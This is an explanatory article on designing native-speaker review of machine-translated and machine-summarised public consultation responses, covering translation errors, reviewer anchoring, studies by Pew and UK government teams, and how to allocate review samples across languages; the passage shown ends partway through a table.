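# Designing native-speaker review of machine-processed public input

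## Why machine-processed public input needs checking by native speakers

Public input is what people write in response to open questions, for example in a government consultation, a free-text survey question or an online deliberation about how AI systems should behave. A large exercise can bring in tens of thousands of answers in dozens of languages, more than most organisers can read. So they use a pipeline, a series of automated steps in which a language model typically translates each answer, lists themes, assigns answers to the themes and writes a summary. In native-speaker review, people who grew up with the original language and read the output language well compare the pipeline's output with what the participant wrote (the source response) and judge whether it preserves the meaning.

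Some of these exercises already inform decisions. The AI developer Anthropic has collected answers from almost 81,000 people across 159 countries and 70 languages about what they want from AI, and it uses them to help shape how it builds its Claude models. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes Claude-powered classifiers that put each interviewee's main wish into a single category. The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on one another's. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) mentions one held during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Global Dialogues, a series about AI that a nonprofit runs on the same platform, reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.

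### One Filipino response, step by step

Take an invented consultation. A health ministry asks the public how clinics should use AI assistants and receives 20,000 responses: 12,000 in English, 4,000 in Spanish, 2,500 in Arabic, 1,000 in Filipino, 400 in Hausa and 100 in Quechua. (The ministry, its figures and its respondents are all made up.) A model translates everything into English, maps it to themes and summarises it. One of the Filipino responses reads:

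*Ilang beses na kaming nagreklamo na hindi kami naiintindihan ng chatbot ng health center. Bahala na kayo kung itutuloy n'yo pa.*

One complaint in Filipino translates roughly as "We've complained several times now that the health centre's chatbot doesn't understand us. Carry on with it if you like, it's your problem." It includes the phrase *bahala na kayo*, which literally means "it's up to you". In some settings that is all it means, but after a complaint like this one, most Filipino readers would take it to mean that the writer wants nothing more to do with the matter.

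The model translates the comment as "We have complained several times that the health center chatbot does not understand us. It is up to you whether to continue." Every word is defensible, but the translation loses the writer's exasperation and, less importantly, whom "we" includes. Filipino has two words for "we" where English has one. The writer chose *kami*, which excludes the person addressed, so here it means the patients and not the officials.

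Next the model reads the pooled translations and proposes "Accuracy of answers", "Privacy", "Leave the decision to health officials" and a dozen other themes. Sixty per cent of the responses were originally in English and five per cent were in Filipino. Hardly anyone who wrote in English complained that the chatbot fails in their own language, so the list has no theme for responses that make this complaint. Building the themes separately for each language causes a different problem. Dahlberg, Dürlich and colleagues (2026), in *Using Multilingual Language Technology to Classify Open-Ended Survey Responses*, warn that topic models, an older statistical way of finding themes, may produce different topics in different languages even when people are talking about similar things. Pooling the translations gives every language the same list, at the risk that the list mostly reflects responses in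 the most common language.

The next step, theme mapping, assigns each response to themes. The first sentence goes to "Accuracy of answers" and the second to "Leave the decision to health officials". Both assignments are reasonable given the translation, but they lead the ministry to count an angry patient among those who trust it to decide.

Finally, suppose 60 of the 1,000 Filipino responses end with some version of *bahala na kayo*, and the model's summary says that Filipino speakers "reported some accuracy problems but were content to leave the decision to officials". Those 60 are 6% of the Filipino responses and 0.3% of the consultation, so the misreading doesn't change any headline figure, but the summary's only sentence about Filipino speakers reverses what they meant.

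Consider who could catch this. An English-speaking analyst who compares the theme with the translation finds a good match. Comparing the summary with the themes turns up nothing either. Even translating the English back into Filipino may not help, because "it is up to you" can quite properly go back as *bahala na kayo*. The mistake shows only to someone who reads the original and hears the tone. (Two such readers might still disagree about one particular respondent, which is why a review needs a way of handling disagreement.)

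### Pew's test of Google Translate

An invented example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Pew Research Center's *The pros and cons of using professional translators vs. Google Translate* provides real numbers for the step from translation to coding. Pew, a US polling organisation, had asked people in 17 societies where they find meaning in life. It had nearly 19,000 answers in 12 languages, more than 11,000 of them not in English, and wanted to sort them with a codebook of 20 codes.

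Pew hired a translation firm whose translators read the answers in the original language and applied the codebook themselves. Translating every answer in full for staff to read would have been slow and cost about four times as much. The firm also sent full translations of a random 10% of the non-English answers for each pairing of country and language (Spanish in Spain and Spanish in the United States were separate pairings). Pew's researchers coded these translations and used their decisions as the benchmark. They later coded the same 10% again from Google Translate's English translations.

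Pew compared both the translators' coding of the originals and the staff's coding of Google's translations with the benchmark. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Because one answer can have several codes, the figures for the whole codebook use a version of alpha that gives partial credit when two coders agree on most of the codes.

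| Pew's comparison with the benchmark | Translators coding the originals | Staff coding Google translations |
|---|---|---|
| All non-English answers | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Greek | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Korean | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Code "Don't know/refused" | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Code for service and civic engagement | 0.73 | 0.56 |

In the top row, Google's free, instant translation looks almost as good as professional translation. That was true in most languages, but in Greek and Korean it was much worse. One Greek answer suggests why. Google translated it as "No supply matter matter data of the statements we are", which no coder could categorize. The professional translation was "There is nothing that satisfies me now given the situation we live in", which clearly belonged under "difficulties and challenges".

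The "Don't know/refused" category has a subtler and probably more worrying problem. Many of Google's translations were the single word "none", which may mean that nothing gives the respondent's life meaning, an answer Pew codes as a difficulty, or that the respondent is skipping the question. Staff who couldn't see the original wording, and didn't know how people in that country decline to answer, had little basis for choosing between the two.

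These numbers call for some caution. Pew's staff made both the benchmark and the Google codings, so any habits they had in applying the codebook would increase agreement between the two and make Google look better. But the firm that coded the originals also supplied the benchmark's translations, so a translator's reading of an unclear answer could have shaped both the firm's codings and the benchmark. Pew also had roughly 1,000 answers in most languages, so a tenth is about 100 per language, and Pew claims only a general sense of reliability at that level. The Greek and Korean gaps are large enough to take seriously, but the numbers aren't reliable to the second decimal.

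The version of Google Translate in that test is also old, so its scores don't carry over to a current model, and word salad like the Greek example should be rarer. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), major errors in Google's translations of summaries stayed below 2.5% in every language, with relatively higher rates in Georgian and Khmer. However, another language model judged those translations, and the summaries were much tidier than what people type into a comment box. *Translating answers to open-ended questions in a multilingual survey context* (Dorer, 2021) treats open-ended survey answers as a separate translation task with its own difficulties. Native speakers still find problems when they check. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), two native speakers per language reviewed labels that had first been attached to machine translations,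 and they sometimes changed the labels after seeing the original text. Those texts were chatbot replies, so the parallel with public input is loose.

Better translation also changes the kind of mistake that gets through. The coder could see that something was wrong with the garbled Greek, but nothing in "It is up to you whether to continue" shows that it is a mistake.

The design of Pew's test still shows that high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in individual languages. In the invented consultation, suppose the pipeline badly misreads 2% of the Spanish responses, 4% of the Arabic, 8% of the Filipino, 20% of the Hausa and 40% of the Quechua, and none of the English. That is 380 of the 20,000 responses, or 1.9%. The ministry could truthfully report 98% accuracy while badly misreading two in five Quechua responses. Pew found its weak spots because it sampled every country and language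 pairing and then examined each language separately.

### The European Parliament summaries

Pew's test stops before the last step of the pipeline, summarisation. The closest evidence on that step is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which examines whether machine summaries represent speakers equally well whatever language they spoke. It uses 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period chosen because the Parliament still published official translations. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3) summarised each debate by four methods, applying each method once to the official English translation and once to the original mix of languages, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

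To score the summaries, another model extracted what each one attributed to a given speaker. The researchers then compared that extract with the speaker's actual speech, in the original language, using BERTScore, which turns words into vectors and measures how closely two texts match. They scored each speaker separately because ordinary BERTScore can rank a wrong summary above a fair one. In a toy debate about office spending on doughnuts, it gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped the positions of the man for and the man against, and only 0.62 to a fair paraphrase. When each speaker was scored separately, the fair paraphrase ranked higher, but only by 0.56 to 0.50.

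The largest effect came from a speaker's position in the debate, not their language. Under the plain method, most of the models represented speakers in the middle worst, and the two small models left many of them out altogether. Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention didn't fix this, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the results helped. If a consultation pipeline feeds responses to the summariser in blocks by language, such as all the Arabic and then all the Filipino, the same effect could put languages in the middle at a disadvantage.

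But the summaries also represented speakers of lower-resource languages less well across the models. Cunningham and his co-authors grouped the languages by how many Wikipedia articles each has, as a proxy for how much training text the models had seen. Summarising speech by speaker first did little to narrow the gap. For speeches in the middle of a debate, the two small models showed no detectable language gap, but only because they represented nearly everyone there so badly. The researchers had expected the gap to disappear when the summaries were made from the official English translations, but it remained.

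They suggest that the official translations had themselves lost something, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. That could be right. Another possible cause is a weak multilingual embedding model, the software that turns the words into vectors, and they partly concede this when they mention the limits of such models. Even a perfect English summary of a speech in a very low-resource language scores well only if the model places the original speech close to its English equivalent. Where the model is weak, the score drops even though the summary is accurate. Either a weak model or lossy official translations would keep scores low whichever translation the summary started from, so the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The study also had few speeches in the smallest languages.

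Three human experts checked a sample of 30 extracts and found 96% of the extractions accurate, but they were only checking the extracts against the English summaries. Whether the summaries match the speeches remains unknown for the lowest-resource languages. The automatic metric is weakest in these languages, where it is most needed. Someone who reads the language could check by comparing the speech and its summary side by side.

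### What the organisers of Global Dialogues report

Global Dialogues is a useful case because its organisers have published a fair amount about how it works. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study from Prolific, which recruits the participants, says the questions are translated into seven languages by machine, together with "human cultural adaptation". The platform translates the answers automatically in real time, and the case study describes no check on those translations. The Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of the series, *Global Dialogues*, doesn't mention one either. The nonprofit's review of its year, *Democracy and AI*, lists AI-enabled translation among its methods but gives no further detail.

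Someone may do this checking even if these publications don't describe it. A recruitment company's case study is partly an advertisement, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* refers readers to a longer report for the methodology and links to the open dataset.

Organizations commonly take more care over translating questions than answers, because a mistranslated question spoils every answer to it, so its wording is worth debating. According to Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022), translators and independent verifiers typically go through at least two rounds of discussion before they agree on a final text. Nobody can do that for 20,000 answers, so the realistic choice is to check some of them.

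Another reason to check early on Remesh is that participants vote on one another's answers, which each of them sees translated into their own language, as Remesh's *Multi-Language Conversations* explains. If the Filipino patient's reply had been translated as "it is up to you whether to continue", a Spanish speaker would have voted on that sentence. Correcting the translation a month later would fix the record of what the patient wrote, but it couldn't recover the votes people would have cast on an accurate translation. Reviewers can still check the translations later because the platform's data export includes each answer as the participant submitted it, next to the translation.

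### Three purposes, three designs

An organiser may want native-speaker review to estimate how often the pipeline goes wrong, compare languages fairly, or find mistakes to fix. People tend to ask for all three at once, but each purpose needs a different sample, and a review designed for one can be badly misleading when used for another.

To estimate what share of Filipino responses the pipeline misread, the ministry needs a random sample in which every Filipino response, however ordinary, has a known chance of being reviewed. If reviewers look for strange translations instead, they will find plenty, but the resulting percentage will depend on how well they searched and won't be a reliable estimate of the error rate. An estimate that about 8% of the Filipino responses are wrong also doesn't identify which ones.

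Comparing languages requires enough items in each one, which a sample proportional to the population won't provide. A random sample of 400 responses from the invented consultation would contain, on average, 240 in English, 80 in Spanish, 50 in Arabic, 20 in Filipino, 8 in Hausa and 2 in Quechua. That is enough to describe the consultation as a whole, but far too few Quechua responses to support any statement about that language. The reviewers also have to apply the same standard. If the Hausa reviewer is strict and the Arabic reviewer is lenient, the comparison measures the difference between the reviewers instead of the difference between the languages.

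The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Dahlberg and his co-authors compared a model's coding of answers about what democracy means with native speakers' coding, on a test set of 100 respondents in each of five languages. Averaged over the languages, the two differed by about 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the category, which the researchers consider good enough to use. But the model overcounted mentions of democracy's outcomes (what it delivers, as opposed to its institutions or values) by about 15 points in Russian and undercounted them by about 13 in Polish. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the measured gap between the two languages is off by nearly 29 points.

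The full survey then found that, when asked what the word democracy brings to mind, Russians talked about outcomes the most and Poles the least. This difference may well be real, and the errors found in the test may have shrunk, since Dahlberg and colleagues used a retrained model for the full count. But the difference is in the same direction as those errors, and an average accuracy figure can't show how much of it came from the respondents and how much from the software.

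To find errors to repair, reviewers should look where mistakes are likely instead of sampling at random. After finding one misread *bahala na kayo*, the ministry can search for every Filipino response that contains *bahala*. Suppose there are 90, and a reviewer reads them all, finds 60 that the pipeline misread and corrects them, which also allows the sentence about Filipino speakers to be corrected. That afternoon's work is probably the most useful of the whole review. But publishing 60 out of 90 as the error rate for Filipino would make the pipeline look far worse than it is, because the search targeted responses that were likely to be wrong. The same reviewer can do the random reading and the targeted search in the same week, provided that the results go into separate files and only the random sample is used to estimate the error rate.

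## What reviewers compare, and whether they see the machine's answer first

Once the ministry has drawn its sample, it has to decide what to show each reviewer. Reviewers always see the source response, which the ministry can pair with the translation, the assigned themes or the summary. Each pairing exposes different mistakes.

### Four comparisons

A reviewer who compares the source response with its translation can catch wrong words, missing sentences and, if the instructions ask about tone, the loss of exasperation in translating *bahala na kayo*. They will also flag losses that don't change what the ministry reports, such as the exclusive "we" in *kami*. They can't catch mistakes the pipeline makes later, such as putting a perfect translation under the wrong theme.

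A reviewer who compares the source response with its themes doesn't need the English text. The reviewer reads the Filipino response, sees the themes "Accuracy of answers" and "Leave the decision to health officials", and rejects the second. This comparison is closer to what the ministry counts. But the reviewer needs a way to record that no listed theme fits, or the complaint that the chatbot fails in Filipino will stay under "Accuracy of answers". In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a test of a UK government tool that sorts consultation responses, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses. The evaluators took this as reassurance that the list hadn't missed any common theme. A multilingual consultation would have to check this separately for each language.

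Checking a summary takes two comparisons, in opposite directions. To find what the summary left out, the reviewer reads 50 responses in Filipino, notes the views in them and looks for each one in the summary. This would reveal that the complaint about language is missing. Since every summary leaves things out, the reviewer also needs a rule for which omissions count, such as any view that appears in at least 5% of the responses in that language.

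To check whether the summary's claims are true, the reviewer starts from a sentence, such as the one about Filipino speakers being content to leave the decision to officials, and reads the responses behind it. This catches claims that are invented, exaggerated or attached to the wrong group. It only works well if the pipeline links each sentence to the responses it came from, which is worth asking for before anyone builds the pipeline. Reviewers still need to search for omissions, because a summary of one true sentence would pass this check.

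### End to end or stage by stage

In end-to-end review, the reviewer compares the source response with the pipeline's final output, without checking the steps in between. In an invented example, native speakers read 200 randomly chosen Filipino responses and reject the themes assigned to 30 of them, so the pipeline has mishandled 15% of the sample. That is the figure to publish because it describes what happened to people's answers, but it doesn't show the technical team which step failed.

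Stage-by-stage review checks the translation against the Filipino, the themes against the translation, and the summary against the themes. It might show that in 21 of the 30 cases the translation lost the point, and that in the other 9 the translation was fine but the theme mapping went wrong. The ministry would then know that a better translation model would help more than clearer theme descriptions. Only the translation check needs someone who reads Filipino, and any careful English reader can do the other two.

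The error rates of the stages don't add up to the total. Reviewers might find fault with 50 of the 200 translations when only 21 of those faults changed a theme. Testing stages separately can also hide a loss that passes from one to the next. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a tool that finds themes in consultation responses and then assigns responses to them. Working alone, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. But for the main test of assignment, the evaluators gave it themes written by people, so a theme it would have missed couldn't lower its score. Both results are useful, but neither measures the total loss across the two stages.

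One of the department's live surveys leaves out a different stage, the machine's handling of the original language. The survey asked residents of Kharkiv about transport, and Foreign Office translators put the Ukrainian answers into English before the tool received them. Researchers agreed with nearly all of the tool's themes, but their agreement doesn't show how well a pipeline handles Ukrainian.

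A sensible compromise is to review the random sample end to end, then trace only the failures back through the stages. The ministry would count failures across all 200 responses and diagnose the 30 that failed. It would miss translation errors that didn't affect the final result, but these matter only if it also plans to publish the translations as quotations.

### English as a control

To keep the arithmetic simple, the invented error rates in the previous section were based on a pipeline that never badly misreads English, but real tools make plenty of mistakes in English. If reviewers reject the themes assigned to 15% of Filipino responses, the ministry can't yet say that the pipeline treats Filipino speakers worse. Perhaps the theme descriptions are vague and reviewers would reject the themes for 15% of English responses too. If they would reject only 4%, that leaves a difference of 11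 percentage points to explain.

The review should include a sample of English responses, put through the same theme mapping and summary and checked by native English speakers under the same instructions. If the English reviewers see the machine's answer first and the Filipino reviewers don't, the comparison is worthless, for reasons given in the next part of this section.

Even a well-run control doesn't completely isolate the effect of language. People who write in Filipino may raise different subjects or write shorter answers, and the two sets of reviewers may differ in strictness. The ministry can check strictness with little extra work by having the Filipino reviewers, who by definition read English well, also review 30 or 40 of the English items. It can then see whether they reject more of those items than the English reviewers do.

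Separating the effect of translation from that of subject matter costs more, because the ministry would have to hire a translator for, say, 100 Filipino responses. It would then run the human translations through the rest of the pipeline, so that only the translation differs between the two versions. If the themes improve, machine translation caused the problem. If they don't, the problem is more likely in the theme list or the mapping, though the human translator may also have lost the tone, which a native speaker can check. Pew used much the same logic when it compared professional and Google translations of the same answers.

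### What happens when reviewers see the suggestion

So far, the reviewer has seen the response and the machine's output together. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who has just read "It is up to you whether to continue" may accept it as a good reading of the Filipino, even if their own would have been angrier. In blind review, the reviewer codes the response before seeing the machine's answer, or without seeing it at all.

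Most of the evidence on anchoring uses a score called F1, which compares two sets of themes while treating one set as correct. Precision is the share of the machine's themes that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the machine found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer gives the Filipino complaint the themes "Accuracy of answers" and "Doesn't work in my language", while the machine gives it "Accuracy of answers" and "Leave the decision to health officials". Precision, recall and F1 are then all one half. Evaluators usually calculate F1 for each response and average the results, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

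F1 is more demanding than simple agreement. Most themes are absent from most responses, so two coders can agree on over 90% of yes-or-no decisions just by marking the same themes absent. F1 ignores the decisions where both coders marked a theme absent. But it treats all errors alike, so recording an angry patient as trusting lowers the score no more than missing a passing remark about privacy.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how suggestions affect people's coding, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook with 20 labels. Five crowdworkers coded each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

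One group of annotators saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three ways: as "Suggested tags" below the excerpt, as "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted in the form they had to fill in. The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, depending on how they were shown. The overlap was this high even when annotators were told that the tags came from an AI.

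The counts also differed between the groups. Annotators who saw no suggestions found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motivation. Annotators who saw the tags as text found it in 19, tying it for second place. An organisation reporting why New Yorkers got vaccinated would therefore have ranked this motivation differently depending on which group's annotations it used.

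GPT-4 also seemed to get much better, although its own labels hadn't changed. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The same thing happened with Llama 3.1, an open model, which went from 0.44 to 0.79.

Perhaps the suggestions simply helped. The crowdworkers who worked alone often disagreed with one another, so their labels are hardly the truth, and some of GPT-4's may have been better. The experiment can't rule that out. But an organiser who wants to know how good the pipeline is needs a standard that the pipeline hasn't influenced, and even a helpful suggestion spoils that. (The help also didn't save any time, a point that matters for the budget.)

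It's less clear how far this applies to native-speaker review. Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and that people with a relationship to the community might reject more of a machine's readings. A Hausa speaker will presumably object to an absurd translation, but it's harder to predict whether they would object to one that is slightly too polite. The experiment used English conversations, so it gives no direct evidence on this.

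### Two UK evaluations

The Department for Transport tested its tool's theme mapping with and without showing reviewers the tool's answers first. In the blind test, people coded 9,098 responses to 11 questions, and the tool's F1 against their coding was 0.75. In the live test, social researchers reviewed the tool's themes for 720 responses to 7 questions and changed whatever they disagreed with. The tool's F1 against the amended version was 0.93.

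Anchoring may not explain the whole gap of 0.18, because the two tests used different questions, themes and coders. Crowdworkers did most of the blind coding. On the three blind questions that the department's own researchers coded, the tool scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.71, an average of about 0.82, which closes roughly 40% of the gap. The department had also upgraded its models for the driving-test consultation that supplied six of the seven live questions.

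The breakdown into precision and recall is more suggestive. In the blind test, recall was 0.90 but precision was only 0.71, so the tool assigned many themes that people hadn't. In the live test, precision was 0.96. Apparently, people coding alone don't assign many of the tool's extra themes, but people who see those themes already assigned tend to keep them. This could be anchoring, or people coding alone may overlook themes that they recognise when shown them, in which case the live figure is closer to the truth. Recording reviewers' answers both before and after they see the machine's answer can at least show how often they change their minds.

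The department concluded that formal review of the theme mapping can be optional, and that people's time is better spent checking the themes and interpreting the results. That may be reasonable for responses in English, but a ministry that machine-translates responses before mapping them can't rely on this conclusion, because none of these tests used machine-translated text.

The Incubator for AI, a UK government team, evaluated a similar tool, Consult, on the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation about health and disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, with the tool's themes already ticked, and could change them. In one phase, two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 responses, and the F1 between them was 0.710. In the next phase, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 responses, and the F1 between the tool and the reviewer was 0.816. The evaluators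 concluded that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process, since agreement between the tool and reviewers was higher than agreement between reviewers.

That ordering can arise even when the tool is wrong quite often. Suppose a tool assigns themes to 1,000 responses and gets 180 wrong, and two reviewers start from its answers. Neither changes a correct answer. Each notices and corrects 60 of the mistakes, including 20 that both notice.

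Each reviewer now agrees with the tool on 940 responses, or 94%. The reviewers agree with each other on only 920, or 92%, because each corrected 40 responses that the other did not. The tool therefore appears to match the reviewers better than they match each other, although it is right only 82% of the time. The remaining 80 mistakes, which neither reviewer noticed, count as agreement among the tool and both reviewers. If reviewers catch mistakes independently and equally often, the tool will have the higher agreement rate whenever each reviewer catches fewer than half of its mistakes.

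This doesn't show that Consult is inaccurate. In the second phase, its reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they were not just accepting its answers without checking them. The ordering could also have an innocent explanation: if human coders are inconsistent in different ways, a competent machine's answers may fall between theirs and agree with each coder more than the coders agree with each other.

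The Department for Transport's figures use kappa, an agreement score interpreted the same way as the alpha in Pew's test.

| Questions in the transport evaluation | Design | People with each other | Tool with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv survey (50 responses) | Not blind | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| One question on transport strategy (50 responses) | Blind | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Eight questions coded by crowdworkers | Blind | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |

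On the eight crowdworker questions, the tool agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05, and nobody had seen its answers. This gives the innocent explanation some support. But the tool had a large lead only on the question where the design wasn't blind, and it was well behind on the blind question that the department's own researchers coded. Those two questions had 50 responses each, too few to settle the matter.

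Consult's two headline scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. A smaller test on responses from an organised campaign shows how much scores can change from one phase to the next. In the first phase, the Incubator for AI compared the tool and two reviewers on the same responses. The tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the following phase the tool scored 0.86. Reviewers could see its answers both times, so anchoring alone can't explain the jump. The low scores also show that people will often overrule a machine when they think it is wrong.

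### Which mistakes people overlook

The calculation above depends on whether reviewers catch more than half of the mistakes, and that depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures supposedly extracted by an AI from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves, so they knew which errors each person missed.

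People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Checking a table isn't much like reading a Hausa complaint, but a garbled translation seems closer to the swapped digits, and a fluent one that conveys the wrong attitude seems closer to the errors that most people missed.

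The experiment also tested a requirement found in many review forms, that reviewers supply the right value whenever they mark one as wrong. Some participants had to do this, while others only had to mark the error. Those who had to supply corrections missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy barely changed. A ministry that mainly wants to find misread responses would therefore do better to collect judgements first and ask for better translations afterwards. Participants who were more favourable to AI also missed more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

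### Native speakers in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue

Native speakers can also help choose the pipeline before it processes anyone's answers. Between April and July 2024, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, ran dialogues on Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes how a GPT-4 pipeline turned their most widely supported answers into short collective statements, first within each group and then across all groups.

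The pipeline had worked in English, but the organisers didn't know whether to keep its instructions and examples in English for participants who wrote in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. They had native speakers translate them, then generated statements from several combinations of English and translated versions. Native speakers picked the set of statements that best reflected the content, culture and language of the original answers, without knowing which combination had produced each set. They always preferred the version with everything in their own language.

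Unlike reviewers who code a response without seeing the machine's answer, these reviewers saw machine output. The organisers hid where each version came from, so nobody could favour the one they expected to be best. This is a good way to choose between pipelines and needs very few items, but it doesn't measure errors, because the best of four versions may still be poor.

For the joint dialogue, native speakers refined machine translations of the questions. They also revised the final statements so that the Hebrew, Arabic and English agreed with one another and with the answers they were based on. Representatives of each side then reviewed together the questions and messages before participants saw them, the statements before the final vote, and the results. Joint review is useful because a fluent native speaker can still choose the word that suits their own side.

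In one discussion, people reviewing the results together cleared up a misunderstanding that a check of the translation might have missed, since even a flawless translation could have left it in place. Israeli Jewish participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7" as a line the other side should not cross. Some reviewers worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. They worked out that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable.

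Nobody reviewed the live translations of participants' answers that people voted on, although the organisers told participants about the machine translation and asked them to write clearly. The case study also doesn't measure how often reviewers changed something. Participants did vote on the final statements, and at least 84% of every group supported each one. That shows people accepted the statements, but it can't show that the statements reflect what they originally wrote, since people can agree with a statement that differs from their own answers.

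### A workable protocol

For theme mapping, the ministry can get most of the benefit of blind review and still learn what reviewers think of the machine's answer. Each item goes through four steps:

1. The reviewer sees only the consultation question and the source response, and writes one sentence about what the person wants the ministry to know, including their attitude.
2. The theme list appears with nothing ticked. The reviewer chooses themes or marks that none fits, and the software locks both answers.
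3. The translation appears, and the reviewer judges whether it preserves the meaning, using the error categories in the rubric.
4. The machine's themes appear. Where they differ from the reviewer's, the reviewer decides whether the machine's choice is better, worse or equally defensible.

The reviewer's opening sentence matters because reviewers have to see a translation to judge it. A reviewer who has already written "fed up, has stopped expecting anything from the clinic" will find it harder to approve "It is up to you whether to continue". The opening sentence also partly compensates for the theme list, which the machine produced, so choosing from it is never completely blind.

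In the last step, the software can show the machine's themes next to a second reviewer's, in random order and without labels. The Israeli and Palestinian reviewers similarly compared versions without knowing their origin. Hiding the source stops people from deferring to the machine or marking its themes down because a machine produced them, but the New York experiment indicates that a plausible suggestion will still influence them.

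The ministry should keep reviewers' answers from both before and after they see the machine's themes. Suppose reviewers working blind disagree with the machine on 40 of 200 Arabic responses, a blind disagreement rate of 20%. After seeing the machine's themes, they decide that they overlooked something in 12 cases, that both readings are defensible in 10, and that the machine is wrong in 18, a confirmed error rate of 9%. If the ministry kept only the final answers, it could not tell in how many of those 12 cases reviewers had really changed their minds and in how many they had deferred to the machine. It should publish both rates and use the blind disagreement rate to compare languages. The English control items go through the same steps.

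Reviewers need to follow a similar order for summaries. After reading a batch of responses, the reviewer lists the main views in it, and only then opens the summary to look for them. Checking whether the summary's claims are true has to come afterwards, because the reviewer must read a claim to check it.

Planted errors show how attentive reviewers are in the steps where they see the machine's output. A native speaker who isn't a reviewer writes some wrong translations and theme assignments, and the organisers mix them with the real ones. Most should be subtle, such as a fluent Filipino translation with the anger taken out, because catching garbled text proves little. Reviewers should know that the set contains planted errors, but not which items they are. The set should also include a few outputs that several native speakers have already approved, to reveal anyone who rejects everything.

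If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted translation errors and also find 30 real ones, the number of real errors may be closer to 50 (30 divided by 0.6). This estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones, so it is better used as a warning than as a published figure. The organisers also have to remove every planted item before anyone calculates an error rate or corrects the data, and it helps to put one named person in charge of that.

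## How many items to review in each language

Blind review is slow, so suppose the ministry can pay for about 600 items from the 8,000 non-English responses, not counting the English control items. The best way to divide those 600 among the five languages depends on whether the ministry wants one overall error rate or a separate rate for each language.

### Four ways to divide 600 items

A simple random sample of 600 of the 8,000 responses, drawn without regard to language, would include 7 or 8 in Quechua on average, but it could easily include 3 or 13.

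Proportional allocation fixes the number of items from each language instead of leaving it to chance. The ministry treats each language as a stratum, a group it samples separately, and draws the same share of each. Here the share is 7.5%, which gives 300 Spanish items, 188 Arabic, 75 Filipino, 30 Hausa and 7 Quechua. Like a simple random sample, this method suits an organiser who mainly wants one overall rate.

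Equal allocation assigns every language the same number of items to review, here 120. There are only 100 Quechua responses, so reviewers read all of them, which leaves 20 reviews unassigned. *Stratified Sampling*, a university lecture, recommends equal allocation for comparing strata, such as languages, because each rate is then estimated from the same number of items, but warns that it makes the overall estimate less precise.

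Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, aims for the most precise overall rate that a fixed number of items can buy. It makes each language's sample proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of responses in the language and p is the error rate the ministry expects. The square root measures how much the answers to "is this one wrong?" vary. It is zero if every item is right and largest if half are wrong. When nearly every item is right, each further item adds little information.

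Suppose the ministry guesses error rates of 3% for Spanish, 8% for Arabic, 8% for Filipino, 20% for Hausa and 30% for Quechua. The products are then about 682, 678, 271, 160 and 46, which add up to about 1,838. Spanish gets 682/1,838 of the 600 items, or 223. Arabic gets 221, Filipino 89, Hausa 52 and Quechua 15.

None of these rules helps much with finding mistakes to repair, which calls for a targeted search.

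### What each division buys

The table compares the rules using the invented error rates from earlier, which are in its first column. The ministry doesn't know these rates, and two of its guesses are well off. For each language, the table gives the 95% confidence interval if reviewers find errors at those rates, rounded to whole items. Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate.

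| Language (invented true rate) | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (2%) | 300 items: 1% to 4% | 223 items: 1% to 4% | 120 items: 0.5% to 6% |
| Arabic (4%) | 188 items: 2% to 8% | 221 items: 2% to 7% | 120 items: 2% to 9% |
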